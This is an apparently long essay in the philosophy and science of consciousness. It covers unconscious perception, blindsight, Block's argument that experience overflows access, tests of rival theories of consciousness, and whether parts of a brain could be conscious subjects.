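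Researchers have responded by measuring awareness in two ways. *New methods, old questions*, a 2025 review, compares them. On an objective measure, a person is unaware of a stimulus only if she can't discriminate it better than chance. On a subjective measure, she is unaware of it if she says she is. The cautious woman counts as aware of the line on the objective measure but unaware on the subjective one.

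Experimenters who use subjective measures can wrongly conclude that someone did not consciously see a stimulus when the person was only cautious about reporting it. Objective measures lead to the opposite error, because experimenters must count a perception as conscious if it helped someone guess correctly, even if it was unconscious. Michel argues in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that many common procedures are too strict in this way, so researchers could miss unconscious perception if it exists.

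### Masked numbers and hidden sums

Researchers can avoid the criterion problem by using stimuli that people can't identify even when they have to guess, and looking for an indirect effect. In masked priming, a first stimulus (the prime) appears for a few hundredths of a second, with a pattern that makes it hard or impossible to see. The participant then responds to a second stimulus, the target. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people a number for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, then asked whether a clearly visible number was larger than 5. People answered faster if the two numbers were both larger or both smaller than 5, although in separate tests they could barely tell whether there had been a hidden number.

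This doesn't prove that they understood the hidden number, because someone who has often pressed the right-hand key for 9 may come to link the sight of a 9 directly with that key. Markus Damian found in 2001 that hidden words had an effect only if participants had already responded to the same words as targets. But Lionel Naccache and Dehaene found an effect from hidden numbers that had never been targets.

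Dirk Vorberg and colleagues (2003) used a small arrow as the prime and a larger one as both mask and target. The longer the interval between them, the more the small arrow affected how quickly people reported the large arrow's direction, whether or not the small arrow also became easier to identify. If one faint experience explained both priming and identification, we would expect them to rise and fall together. This seems to be good evidence that a stimulus can influence behaviour without being experienced, though here it only sped up or slowed down, by a fraction of a second, a response the person was already preparing.

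In a related study, Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau looked for people who could judge the orientation of a masked pattern better than chance but bet on their judgments no better than chance. Participants judged orientation in two intervals, only one of which contained a pattern, and then bet on one of the two judgments. Choosing between two bets, like choosing between two intervals, doesn't require a criterion. Phillips reports that Peters and Lau found no such people. As soon as people could discriminate the pattern, they could also bet sensibly on their judgments.

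The boldest claims about unconscious perception concern reading and arithmetic. A rapidly changing, colourful pattern shown to one eye can hide a picture or sentence shown to the other for a second or more. Using this method, Asael Sklar and colleagues reported in 2012 that odd phrases such as "I ironed coffee" reached awareness sooner than ordinary ones, and that hidden subtractions made people quicker to say the answer. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues later failed to reproduce the phrase effect in a series of experiments. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the arithmetic data and found the evidence much weaker than it had looked.

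One problem with such studies is how researchers pick out the participants who saw nothing. Suppose everyone in an experiment has a 56% chance of correctly telling which of two items is hidden on each trial. If the experimenter tests each person 50 times, nearly a quarter of them will score 50% or less through bad luck. She may then describe this quarter as unaware and drop the others, although both groups see equally well. David Shanks has argued that selecting participants after the fact in this way accounts for a good deal of the evidence for unconscious processing.

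Null results are also hard to interpret. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (2026) points out that they may reflect a real limit on what people can do unconsciously, or only a stimulus that was too weak or a task that was too distracting. The evidence for simple priming has held up much better than the evidence for unconscious reading or arithmetic.

### Blindsight

The primary visual cortex receives most of the signals that travel from the eyes to the cortex, and people who lose part of it report being blind in the matching part of their visual field. The best-studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of this area in his left hemisphere after a road accident at age eight. He says he lost all vision to his right and used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. Yet when experimenters make him choose, he can tell which way something is moving in his blind field, in some conditions almost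 without error. Lawrence Weiskrantz named this blindsight, and textbooks usually present it as discrimination without any awareness.

Phillips thinks that GY consciously sees these things but is reluctant to report it, because his experience is so poor and so unlike ordinary sight. In 1998, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was about 0 when he chose between two intervals and about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was there. The cautious woman's criterion in the table is also about 2 when measured, as psychologists do, from the point halfway between the two averages. For moving stimuli, GY was equally sensitive in both tasks, so caution alone could explain why he denied seeing them.

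Patients' reports of awareness also depend on how the question is worded. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth told GY to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it for lights in his blind field. When they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he pressed it for the same lights across much of that field. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested a patient called GR, who denied all awareness when she had to answer yes or no. They then let her choose between no experience, a weak experience, an almost clear one and a clear one. As Phillips reports, her above-chance accuracy now seemed to be associated with at least a vague experience.

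In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Matthias Michel and Lau reply to Phillips. They accept that patients are sometimes aware of something in the blind field, but they ask what this awareness represents. GY might feel that something has happened without experiencing its direction, perhaps because he has learned to notice his own eye movements. Such a feeling couldn't explain how he reports the direction correctly, just as my being aware that someone is at the door, without being aware of who it is, wouldn't explain my getting the name right. Michel and Lau add that SL, another patient whose graded reports Phillips cites, reported awareness on more than half the trials although she performed at chance in four of the five tasks.

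They put more weight on an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues (2011), who showed GY weaker stimuli in his good field so that he discriminated equally well in both fields. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers in both fields, so he wasn't simply more timid about the blind one. But in the blind field, his bets depended less on whether his answers were right.

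Phillips replies that people can perform equally well using very different experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the lamp's position, while someone who can't recognize shapes can tell from its colour. GY might therefore apply a different standard to each field. People with normal sight provide a similar case. In Lau and Richard Passingham's experiments with masked squares and diamonds, participants identified the shape equally well whether the mask came 33 or 104 milliseconds later, but at the shorter delay they less often said they had seen it. Phillips cites evidence that at 33 milliseconds the shape and the mask merge into a single figure. People could work out the shape from this figure but would naturally hesitate to say they had seen the shape itself.

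This explains the masking result well, because we know what people see at each delay. Michel and Lau object that we have nothing comparable for GY. His reports change when experimenters alter the contrast of a stimulus or move it within his blind field, even if he performs just as well. It isn't clear why his experience should be less visual in one place than in another. They also wonder why he hasn't learned to judge these strange experiences better after many years of testing.

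Another experiment seems at first to favour unconscious perception. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the half of the field, upper or lower, in which a striped patch had *not* appeared. When a high-contrast patch appeared in his blind field, he wrongly named the half containing it 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to name that half (64%). Phillips suggests that GY named the half with the stronger signal unless he took himself to have seen the patch, in which case he named the other half. If he was cautious about taking himself to have seen it, he would keep making the same mistake. This would explain the result, but it is an odd rule for someone who has any sense of which half the patch is in, since he could name the other half every time.

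With static stimuli, GY does better at choosing between two intervals than we would expect from his yes-or-no answers, even after the √2 correction. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that his criterion might vary from trial to trial, which would make him look less sensitive when he answers yes or no but not when he compares two intervals. Phillips accepts this. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should vary for static stimuli but not for moving ones, and suggest that it varies because GY has no experience of static stimuli to keep it steady.

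They also distinguish a response criterion, which governs what a person says, from a perceptual criterion, the level sensory activity must reach before the person experiences anything. The cells that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant, yet nobody hallucinates one, so some sensory activity presumably falls below the level needed for experience. GY's injury might have left much more sensory activity below that level. Phillips objects that one criterion would be enough, and that instructions like those Stoerig and Barth gave are more likely to change what people say than what they experience.

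I expect parsimony to count for little here, since the brain does more than one thing with sensory signals anyway. Phillips's explanation is persuasive for moving stimuli, where the two measures of GY's sensitivity agree. The case for unconscious perception is stronger for static stimuli, but it now depends on how to explain a shifting criterion in a few patients, so it is much weaker than psychologists used to claim.

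### Whether better methods would help

In *Studying unconscious processing*, published in July 2025, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, who have different theoretical backgrounds, agreed on ten recommendations for designing, analysing and reporting experiments on the topic, and listed nine issues that they had not settled. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes most of the recommendations but predicts that deep disagreement would remain even if everyone followed them. Another response, *If consensus on studying unconscious processing is the answer*, calls for a better definition of what counts as conscious.

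Recent work on rating scales gives some support to this pessimism. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) notes that both blindsight and unconscious perception in healthy people seem to disappear when participants can report weak experiences, though it doesn't deny that either is possible. But participants using these scales also need a criterion for choosing between "no experience" and "weak experience". *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025) points out that researchers have used the same kind of scale to argue that blindsight doesn't exist and that unconscious working memory does. The results depend partly on how researchers set up the scale, and no experimental setting is free of criteria. GR's ratings are therefore weaker evidence for Phillips than they first appear.

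Researchers also disagree about what experimenters should hold constant. Conscious perceptions usually involve stronger sensory signals than unconscious ones, so a difference between the two might be due to signal strength and not to consciousness. Michel and Lau therefore want experimenters to control for signal strength. A critic could object that a strong signal may be part of what makes a perception conscious, so controlling for it would be like studying the advantages of being tall while controlling for the length of people's bones. Michel and Lau answer that signal strength and consciousness can vary separately, as they do in blindsight. In a January 2026 blog post, *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel says this answer is too simple. It won't persuade Phillips either, because he denies that the two vary separately in blindsight.

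### When a perception is the person's own

Even if people don't experience the small arrow in Vorberg's experiments, it doesn't follow that they perceive it unconsciously. Perhaps only their visual systems register it, as they register disparity.

In their debate about unconscious perception, Phillips and Block discuss two conditions for perception that they take from Tyler Burge. The first is that perception involves constancies, which let someone represent a plate as round when she sees it from the side, or a shirt as the same blue in sunlight and lamplight. Merely responding to the light reaching the eye doesn't do this. Weiskrantz's first blindsight patient, DB, seems to lack colour constancy in his blind field, so any colour information he picks up there may not count as perception. The second is that the representation must be available to the individual as a whole, typically by guiding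 what she does. Burge thinks that representations of masked stimuli, and those in blindsight, can meet both conditions without being conscious.

Guiding a person's movement can't be enough by itself to make a representation hers. In an experiment by Laure Pisella and colleagues (2000), people reached for a target that sometimes jumped sideways, and were told to stop if it did. Their hands often swerved to the new position anyway. Something in each person's brain represented the target's new position and used this to steer the hand, against what the person was trying to do. It would be strange to treat that representation as hers just because it guided her action.

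Attention is a harder case. Yi Jiang and colleagues (2006) showed erotic pictures to one eye and hid them from view by showing a changing pattern to the other. Participants couldn't say which side a picture was on, but heterosexual men then did better at a visual task on the side where a naked woman had appeared. The effect depended on whom the man was attracted to, which is a fact about the whole person. But a person doesn't have to perceive whatever draws his attention. These men couldn't use the picture for any purpose of their own, or even guess where it was.

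This suggests that a perceptual state belongs to the perceiver to the extent that she can use it for whatever she is trying to do. Such ownership comes in degrees, like Stich's inferential integration. The small arrow has some connection to the participants' purposes, since it speeds their responses only because they intend to respond to arrows, but they can't decide to do anything else with it. GY deliberately uses what he picks up in his blind field to answer whatever question the experimenter asks, so the state that informs his answer is as much his own as many ordinary perceptions are.

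The best evidence for one half of the claim usually comes with weak evidence for the other. GY's answers are clearly his, but because he can choose on the basis of what he picks up, a sceptic can say that he must have experienced something. Experimenters can be more confident that people didn't experience a masked arrow, but this is partly because those people can do so little with it. A sceptic who treats every deliberate choice as a sign of experience would rule out unconscious perception by definition. In *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, Phillips makes a similar complaint about defenders of unconscious perception, whose standard arguments he thinks rely on contentious background assumptions.

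### What remains if the sceptics are right

If Phillips is right, people consciously experience everything they perceive, even if only faintly. But on his view, they can still have conscious experiences that they don't acknowledge. The blindsight patient GY sincerely says that he sees nothing to his right, and Phillips's view implies that he is often mistaken.

Even if Phillips's argument succeeds, visual systems may represent more than people experience. Julesz's viewers consciously saw a square floating in front of the page, but nobody thinks they experienced the disparity their visual systems used to compute its depth. On functional theories such as Shea's, the state that registered the disparity had content whether or not any such state could be conscious, so sceptics about unconscious perception can accept that it had content. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality theory may deny that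 it did, but experiments on masking and blindsight give them no new reason to.

Ludwig and Munroe would refuse for the reason they gave earlier, that little of the ordinary notion of representation applies to the visual system. But they accept that talk of representations helps scientists predict illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a drawing of a railway track, and the upper one looks longer, supposedly because the visual system takes it to be further away. This explanation works only if some state of the visual system varies with distance in normal scenes and here has the value it would normally have for a more distant bar. That state is wrong about the drawing in the same way as the state that registers depth in Julesz's patterns, even if neither is a representation in the ordinary sense.

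## Whether experience can outrun what a thinker can report

A person's visual system measures retinal disparity without making the result available to her reasoning or speech, so most researchers assume that she doesn't experience the measurement. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block asks how anyone could find out whether this is true, and whether phenomenal consciousness, or what a person experiences, can include more than she has access to.

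### Block's puzzle

Fodor thought that much of early vision takes place in modules, closed off from the rest of the mind. A state inside one of these modules might register where brightness changes sharply. To find out whether anyone experiences that state, we could start with clear cases, in which people are sure what they are experiencing and we have no reason to doubt them. We would find out what brain activity these cases share, then look for the same activity inside the module.

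In the clear cases of experience, people can also report what they experience, so the brain processes that make reporting possible are active too. If we count those processes as part of the neural basis of experience, nothing inside a module can be conscious, but if we leave them out, something might be. So we seem to need to know whether experience requires the ability to report it before we can look for its neural basis.

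Block's example is a patient known as G.K., who can identify a single object on either side of him. When there is an object on each side, he identifies the one on the right and says he doesn't see the other. Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned his brain while he looked at faces. The fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly when people see faces, was almost as active when he denied seeing a face on the left as when he reported one. His denial is consistent with two explanations: he may have experienced the face but had no access to the experience, or activity in that region may not be enough for experience unless the processes behind reporting are also active.

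Chemists can draw conclusions about water so far away that no signal from it could reach us, because they are already confident that our access to water is not part of what water is. Few people are as confident that access is not part of what experience is. Block takes David Papineau to hold that it is, which would mean that G.K. did not experience the face. David Chalmers is more cautious. Researchers find the neural basis of experience by relying on what people can report or use, so he doubts that they could still trust that basis as a sign of experience in someone who can do neither.

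Block thinks we should ask about access rather than report. Someone who is completely paralyzed, or who has lost language to brain damage, can be in pain without being able to say so. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain responded as a healthy person's does, and the response lasted 30 seconds, until they asked her to stop. She couldn't report anything in the ordinary sense, but she had apparently understood the request and acted on it.

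Block also distinguishes what experience depends on from what it consists in. Bananas need air and light to grow, but neither is an ingredient of bananas. Access might likewise be necessary for experience without being part of it. In 2007 Block argued only that access is not part of experience.

Block proposes to escape this circularity by choosing the theory that best explains all the evidence together. Astronomers can estimate the errors in their measurements of the Moon only by making more measurements, so they build models of the Moon and of their instruments and keep the ones that predict best. Block thinks we can similarly test assumptions about access by seeing which ones make psychology and neuroscience fit together.

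### Letters and rectangles

The psychological evidence begins with Sperling, who in 1960 showed people arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. They said they had seen all or nearly all of the letters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared to indicate which row to report, and people could name all or nearly all the letters in that row. They hadn't known which row he would choose, so they must still have had information about most of the array when the tone sounded. Someone who can name three of the four letters in any row, for example, has information about roughly ¾ × 12 = 9 letters. According to Hanover College's account of the experiment, this advantage was gone when the tone was delayed by about half a second.

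In *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (2003), Landman and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect. Participants looked at eight rectangles for half a second. After a blank interval, the rectangles came back with a line pointing to one of them, and participants had to say whether that one had turned. To estimate how many rectangles someone remembered, psychologists correct for guessing. Suppose she remembers *K* of *N* rectangles. The line points to one she remembers with probability *K/N*, and she then answers correctly. Otherwise she guesses "changed" with some probability *g*. If *H* is how often she says "changed" when the rectangle has changed, and *F* is how often she says it when it hasn't, then:

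*H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g*

*F = (1 − K/N)g*

*K = N(H − F)*

With eight rectangles, someone who says "changed" on 70% of the trials with a change and 20% of the others has therefore remembered four.

Participants usually remembered four rectangles when the line appeared with the second set. When it appeared with the first set, they remembered nearly all eight. When it appeared in the blank interval, they remembered between six and seven, even if the rectangles had been gone for 1.5 seconds. They did no worse when either size or orientation might change than when only size might, which suggests that they had stored whole rectangles rather than one feature of each.

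Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) used displays of up to 32 figures to test whether the information survived only as an after-image on the retina. A flash of light straight after the display removed the after-image. A flash one second later had no effect, but a pattern shown in the same place at that time reduced people's memory to about four figures. Without the pattern, a late cue still let them use information about roughly 16 of the 32. This longer-lasting store is therefore probably in the cortex.

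Block argues that people experience the specific shape of nearly every letter or rectangle, but that working memory, which they use to reason and report, has room for only about four. Other research suggests a similar limit. Rhesus monkeys that watched experimenters put apple slices into two buckets went to the bucket with four rather than three, but they chose at random between three and eight. Block accepts that each letter is accessible in one sense, because a cue can bring it into working memory. But the letters can't all be there at once, so he concludes that experience "overflows" access.

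### Fitting the psychology to the brain

Block then looks for something in the brain that would explain the overflow. Frontal regions largely control working memory, whereas he thinks visual experience depends on activity towards the back of the head. His main example is V5, a visual area that responds to motion. If experimenters stimulate it with a magnetic pulse, people see moving flashes. When Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh also stimulated V1, an earlier visual area, about 50 milliseconds later, the flashes mostly looked stationary. Signals take about that long to travel back from V5 to V1, so experiencing motion seems to require a recurrent loop between the two areas.

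Groups of neurons in the visual areas compete, and the winners trigger frontal activity that makes their content widely available. Sid Kouider and colleagues found that the losing groups can also be strongly active. They distracted people by having them search for upper-case words. The people said they were aware of lower-case words but could hardly identify them. These words strongly activated visual areas without triggering the corresponding frontal activity.

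If such strong losing activity is enough for experience, provided it is recurrent, we can explain how someone could experience twelve letters while having access to four. Block argues that we would have no mechanism to explain this difference if the frontal activity had to be part of every experience. He therefore prefers the first assumption, and predicts that the brain's response to the letters nobody asks about will turn out to be recurrent.

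However, the same neural activity could explain Sperling's results without any extra experience. Dehaene and his colleagues agree that strong losing activity exists, but they call it preconscious. This activity could hold information about all twelve letters until the tone directed attention to one row. If viewers didn't experience all the letters in detail, there is no overflow for Block's mechanism to explain. Block's argument therefore rests mainly on what the viewers say they saw.

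### Whether to believe the viewers

Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that viewers mistake what they could experience for what they do experience. A viewer might think he is experiencing every letter because he can experience any letter he attends to, just as someone might think the light in a refrigerator is always on because it is on whenever he looks.

Block answers that people say they see the whole array even if nobody asks them to pick out a letter, so they aren't relying on how easily they can pick one out. He also cites experiments by Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues, who used a grid of 25 squares with dots in all but one. They showed half the dots and then, after a short gap, the other half. People could find the empty square exactly when the two displays looked to them like a single grid, which suggests that their judgments about how things looked were accurate. But all the dots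 were alike, so someone could see a single grid without experiencing a different shape in each square.

Block himself describes a case in which people are wrong about how much detail they take in. George McConkie and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and displayed normal text only from a few letters to the left of where the reader was looking to 15 letters to the right. They scrambled everything else, but readers had the impression of a page of normal text. Block's explanation is that readers don't realize they build up the page over many glances. He may be right, but their mistake is similar enough to the one Dehaene attributes to Sperling's viewers that we can't just take the viewers' word for how much they saw.

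Dehaene and colleagues also appeal to change blindness, people's frequent failure to notice even a large difference between two pictures that alternate with a blank in between. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because noticing that a chimney has vanished requires comparing the two pictures, and someone might see the chimney clearly in the first without making the comparison. Daniel Simons and Ronald Rensink, two of the psychologists who discovered the effect, later accepted that it doesn't show that people see little.

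A critic can also agree that the viewers saw all the letters, but say that Block reads too much into their report. They might experience each item as a letter without experiencing it as an R or a K, as someone can see that a distant crowd is made up of faces without seeing any particular features. Their experience would be generic until the tone directed their attention to a row. Block thinks this is implausible for Landman's experiment, because people look straight at the display for half a second and the rectangles don't seem vague to them. His argument is somewhat convincing for the rectangles, but less so for twelve letters shown for a twentieth of a second.

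The cue may even produce some of the experience that the viewers report. *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* describes an experiment in which directing people's attention after a stimulus had disappeared could make them consciously perceive it. This doesn't prove that Sperling's tone worked the same way. But Block's argument assumes that a later cue only selects from what people have already experienced, and that assumption now needs its own evidence. Generic experience before the cue, together with experience produced by the cue, is a good alternative explanation of why people say they saw everything and can name any row.

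Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett object more broadly that a state with no possible influence on what a person thinks or does cannot be conscious. If surgeons disconnected the colour areas of a man's brain from the rest of it, he would deny seeing colours, and no later test on him could show that an experience of red remained. But Block's claim doesn't require experiences like that, as Phillips points out in *In defense of a distinction* (2026). Each of Sperling's letters could have influenced what the viewer said if the tone had picked out its row. The objection is more serious for the representations inside modules that Block began with.

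### Where four theories draw the boundary

In 2022 supporters of the leading theories of consciousness debated them in public, and in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) they set out what each theory covers. The table below compares four of the theories, and its last column applies them to Sperling's experiment.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | What it leaves unconscious | Letters in the rows nobody asks about |
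|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Its content spreads through a network that shares information widely across the brain | For example, strong activity in visual areas that attracts no attention | Viewers don't experience their specific shapes |
| Higher-order | Another state represents the person as being in it, or marks it as reliable | Any visual state without such a companion | Depends on how much detail the higher-order state adds or picks out |
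| Local recurrent processing | Visual areas exchange signals in both directions | The first forward sweep of signals, even if it registers a face | Viewers experience them if the exchange takes place |
| Integrated information | It belongs to the part of the brain that is most unified in how its elements affect one another | Everything outside that part | Viewers could experience them without attending to them |

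Dehaene defends workspace theory, which holds that consciousness requires attention and that experience is sparse. He expects content to enter the workspace abruptly, which he calls ignition. In his experiment with Claire Sergent, people watched for a number word in a rapid stream of letters and used a joystick to rate how visible it had been. They mostly rated it either fully visible or not visible at all, as we would expect if it entered the workspace either completely or not at all. Workspace theorists can explain why so much visual processing never affects what people say, but by their standard people don't consciously experience any of Block's extra letters.

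Brown (2014) explains in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* that Block's overflow argument also challenges higher-order theories, since they treat awareness of one's own states as a kind of cognitive access. But a higher-order state may be less demanding than a thought. In some versions of these theories, it works automatically at the subpersonal level and does little more than mark how reliable a visual representation is. Stephen Fleming, who presented these theories in the debate, allows that many animals could have such states. A supporter could also say that the higher-order state represents the viewer as seeing twelve letters but doesn't specify which letters, so the experience would be generic.

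Victor Lamme's recurrent-processing theory is the closest of the four to Block's view. Lamme thinks that recurrent processing among visual areas is sufficient for experience, regardless of what the person can attend to, think or say. *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone* reports a result that is difficult for him to explain. A pattern mask should disrupt local recurrent processing in early vision, but people shown masked words could sometimes consciously recognize them if a cue followed. Lamme could reply that the cue started recurrent processing in higher visual areas, where the brain had already registered the word unconsciously. But it is unclear what that processing would add, since he introduced recurrence to explain how the visual system organizes basic features such as figure and background.

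Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies experience with a structure of causes and effects in the brain, not with anything the brain computes. Its supporters use a quantity called phi to measure how far a network acts on itself as a whole, and they think the part of the brain with the most phi is probably towards the back. A visual module outside that part would contribute nothing to the person's experience, so the theory doesn't imply that every visual module is conscious.

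### Taking away the report

If reporting an experience produces brain activity of its own, experimenters might mistake that activity for part of the experience. In binocular rivalry, for instance, one eye is shown a face and the other a house, and the viewer sees them alternately. She usually presses a key at each switch, so researchers record the decision to press along with the change in what she sees. In a no-report study, she just looks, and they infer the switches from her eye movements, for example.

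*On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compare conscious perception with and without a report. When people don't report what they perceive, activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, usually falls considerably, while activity in sensory areas stays much the same. This counts against theories on which conscious perception involves activity across very large parts of the brain. But most of the studies still found a link between conscious perception and some prefrontal areas, particularly the inferior frontal cortex.

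The remaining frontal activity is difficult to interpret, because someone who presses no key can still notice that the face has turned into a house, wonder when it will change back, and remember the change afterwards. Any of these thoughts might account for the activity. A no-report study removes the act of reporting, but not access. It also could not reveal an experience that the person had no access to, since researchers trust eye movements as a sign of what she sees only because they matched people's reports in earlier tests.

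### A test with both sides involved

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of the two theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on an experiment, what each theory predicted and which results would count as failures. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

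The researchers measured brain activity in 120 of the 256 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where activity occurs, and in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which shows its timing more precisely. The other 34 were patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls. All of them saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they watched for two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant. This let the researchers study how the brain responded to clearly visible things that people didn't have to act on.

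The researchers first asked where the brain held information about what people saw. A computer program could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using prefrontal electrodes. Both theories allow for this. But the participants also saw which way each face was turned, and prefrontal activity contained almost no information about this. The only exception was in the magnetoencephalography data, where the program was right 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and that signal might have leaked from the back of the brain. The researchers also found no prefrontal information about the identity of particular faces or objects.

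The next test concerned how the brain sustains an experience. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many prefrontal electrodes showed the first burst, but none of the 655 showed both, although electrodes in visual areas did. This was the most serious failure for workspace theory, since a face giving way to a blank screen is an obvious change in what someone experiences. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture. It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, which was enough to pass the agreed test, but information about which way a face was turned soon faded.

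Finally, the researchers measured how areas of the brain coordinated their activity. Integrated information theory required high-frequency synchrony between early and later visual areas for as long as the experience lasted. They found only brief synchrony at lower frequencies, which was the theory's most serious failure, although only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas. The agreed measure didn't support workspace theory either, but another measure, which the researchers hadn't planned to use for this test, showed brief prefrontal connections at about the right time.

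These failures are more informative than most negative results, because the pictures were easy to see and both sides had accepted the methods. They mainly affect claims about where and when consciousness arises in the brain. Either side could keep its central idea and revise its account of the brain. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. Dehaene says the workspace should not be equated with the prefrontal cortex, because it also includes parietal areas. But he holds that any conscious content should be represented in both areas, so the missing information about faces is still a problem for him. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the theories in monkeys and mice as well.

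The results don't settle whether experience overflows access. Participants saw one picture at a time, in the middle of the screen, and could presumably have described it if asked. A test of overflow would have needed something that people experienced but had no room for in working memory.

### Access as part of the definition

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues think the two sides disagree partly because Block introduced phenomenal and access consciousness as two kinds of consciousness. They propose treating them as two conditions that every conscious state must meet, so that a state meeting only one is unconscious. A conscious state must have content of a kind that could feel some way to the person, and other systems must have access to that content, so that it can at least minimally influence what she thinks or does.

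Suppose a man suddenly notices that his refrigerator has stopped humming, and feels that he had been hearing it all along. Block could say that the man experienced the hum before he had access to it. The new proposal implies that the hum had only the potential to feel like something until he gained access to it, perhaps in retrospect.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues compare the two groups of theories with two old theories of colour vision. One explained it by three types of receptor and the other by opposed pairs of colours such as red and green, and each turned out to be right about a different stage. Integrated information theory and recurrent-processing theory might similarly explain what an experience is like, while workspace and higher-order theories explain how the person comes to have it at all. If so, researchers should compare theories of access with other theories of access, and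 theories of content with other theories of content.

Phillips replies that this settles the dispute by definition. Block's distinction can be restated as two conditions, and he claims that a state can meet one without the other. If we reserve "conscious" for states that meet both, we still have to ask whether there is ever something it is like to be in a state that nobody has access to. The new definition gives us no way to answer that question and makes it harder to ask. Phillips adds that philosophers already distinguish what makes an experience the particular experience it is from what makes it an experience at all.

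This seems right. Phillips defends the distinction even though he doubts the standard evidence for unconscious perception, and so has no obvious interest in protecting a distinction that Block uses to argue for experience without access. One can accept that the distinction makes sense and still think that experience and access always occur together.

The proposal's distinction between access and report is more useful. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues hold that experience can't exceed access but can exceed report, because reporting also requires memory and often language. If one of Sperling's viewers insists that he saw the whole array but can't name most of the letters, they think he may still be right, because he may have had some access to all of them. Block's definition of access is stricter. He counts a content as accessed only if it is already in working memory, where reasoning and speech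 can use it without further processing. Part of the disagreement about the twelve letters is therefore about how much influence a content must have to count as accessed. No definition of access will settle whether the viewer experienced an R or only some letter or other.

### Access without endorsement

Even the strictest of these theories requires much less than reflective endorsement for a state to be conscious. A woman who looks at Julesz's patterns can report that a square seems to float in front of the page, and she can wonder why, so on workspace theory her experience is conscious. Yet she knows that the page is flat and, if asked, would deny that a square is floating in front of it. On a higher-order theory, her experience is conscious only if she has a further state that represents her as seeing the square. She doesn't need to have considered whether she is right to see it that way,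 and on the less demanding versions, the further state isn't something she thinks.

Supporters of both theories can count the tired father's urge to shout as conscious just as readily as Block can, because the father knows that he feels it.

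## Whether parts of one brain could have experiences of their own

Block thinks that Sperling's viewers experience letters they can't name, but he takes those experiences to be the viewers' own. A bolder claim is that some experiences in a person's head belong to a subject other than that person. For example, when a woman looks at Julesz's patterns and sees a floating square, part of her visual system might experience the disparity between the patterns, even though she doesn't.

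In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules discuss what they call the conscious subsystems hypothesis, which holds that brains contain subsystems whose experiences are inaccessible to the subject who reports her own. They work with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, and they wanted to know whether a human brain might contain far more subjects than a chicken's.

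The hypothesis goes beyond Block's claim because it requires a second subject as well as an inaccessible experience. Block could be right about the letters even if only the viewer experienced them. Fischer and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that experiences belong to different subjects if they aren't integrated with or accessible to one another, but they note that this is controversial.

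### The argument from organisation

Many theories hold that a system is conscious because of how it is organised. If so, a part of the brain with the right organisation should be conscious too. Fischer and colleagues set out one version of the argument:

1. Some neural subsystems would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. A subsystem that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.
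3. So some neural subsystems are conscious.

Global workspace theory might seem to support the first premise. St. Jules has pointed out that a subsystem can broadcast information among its own parts, as the whole brain can. For example, the visual system might send an estimate of depth to several of its components but not to the systems for speech and planning. If broadcasting across the brain produces an experience for the person, it isn't obvious why broadcasting within the visual system shouldn't produce one for that system.

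One of Block's thought experiments from 1978 suggests a reason to accept the second premise. He imagined a head full of little men, each following a simple rule, who together do everything a human brain does. Block meant this as an objection to functionalism, which implies that the whole arrangement has a mind. Some functionalists accept that implication, so they also have to accept that one mind can be made of others, because the men are still conscious while they follow their rules. Other theorists avoid this by adding a condition that conscious systems can't contain other conscious systems.

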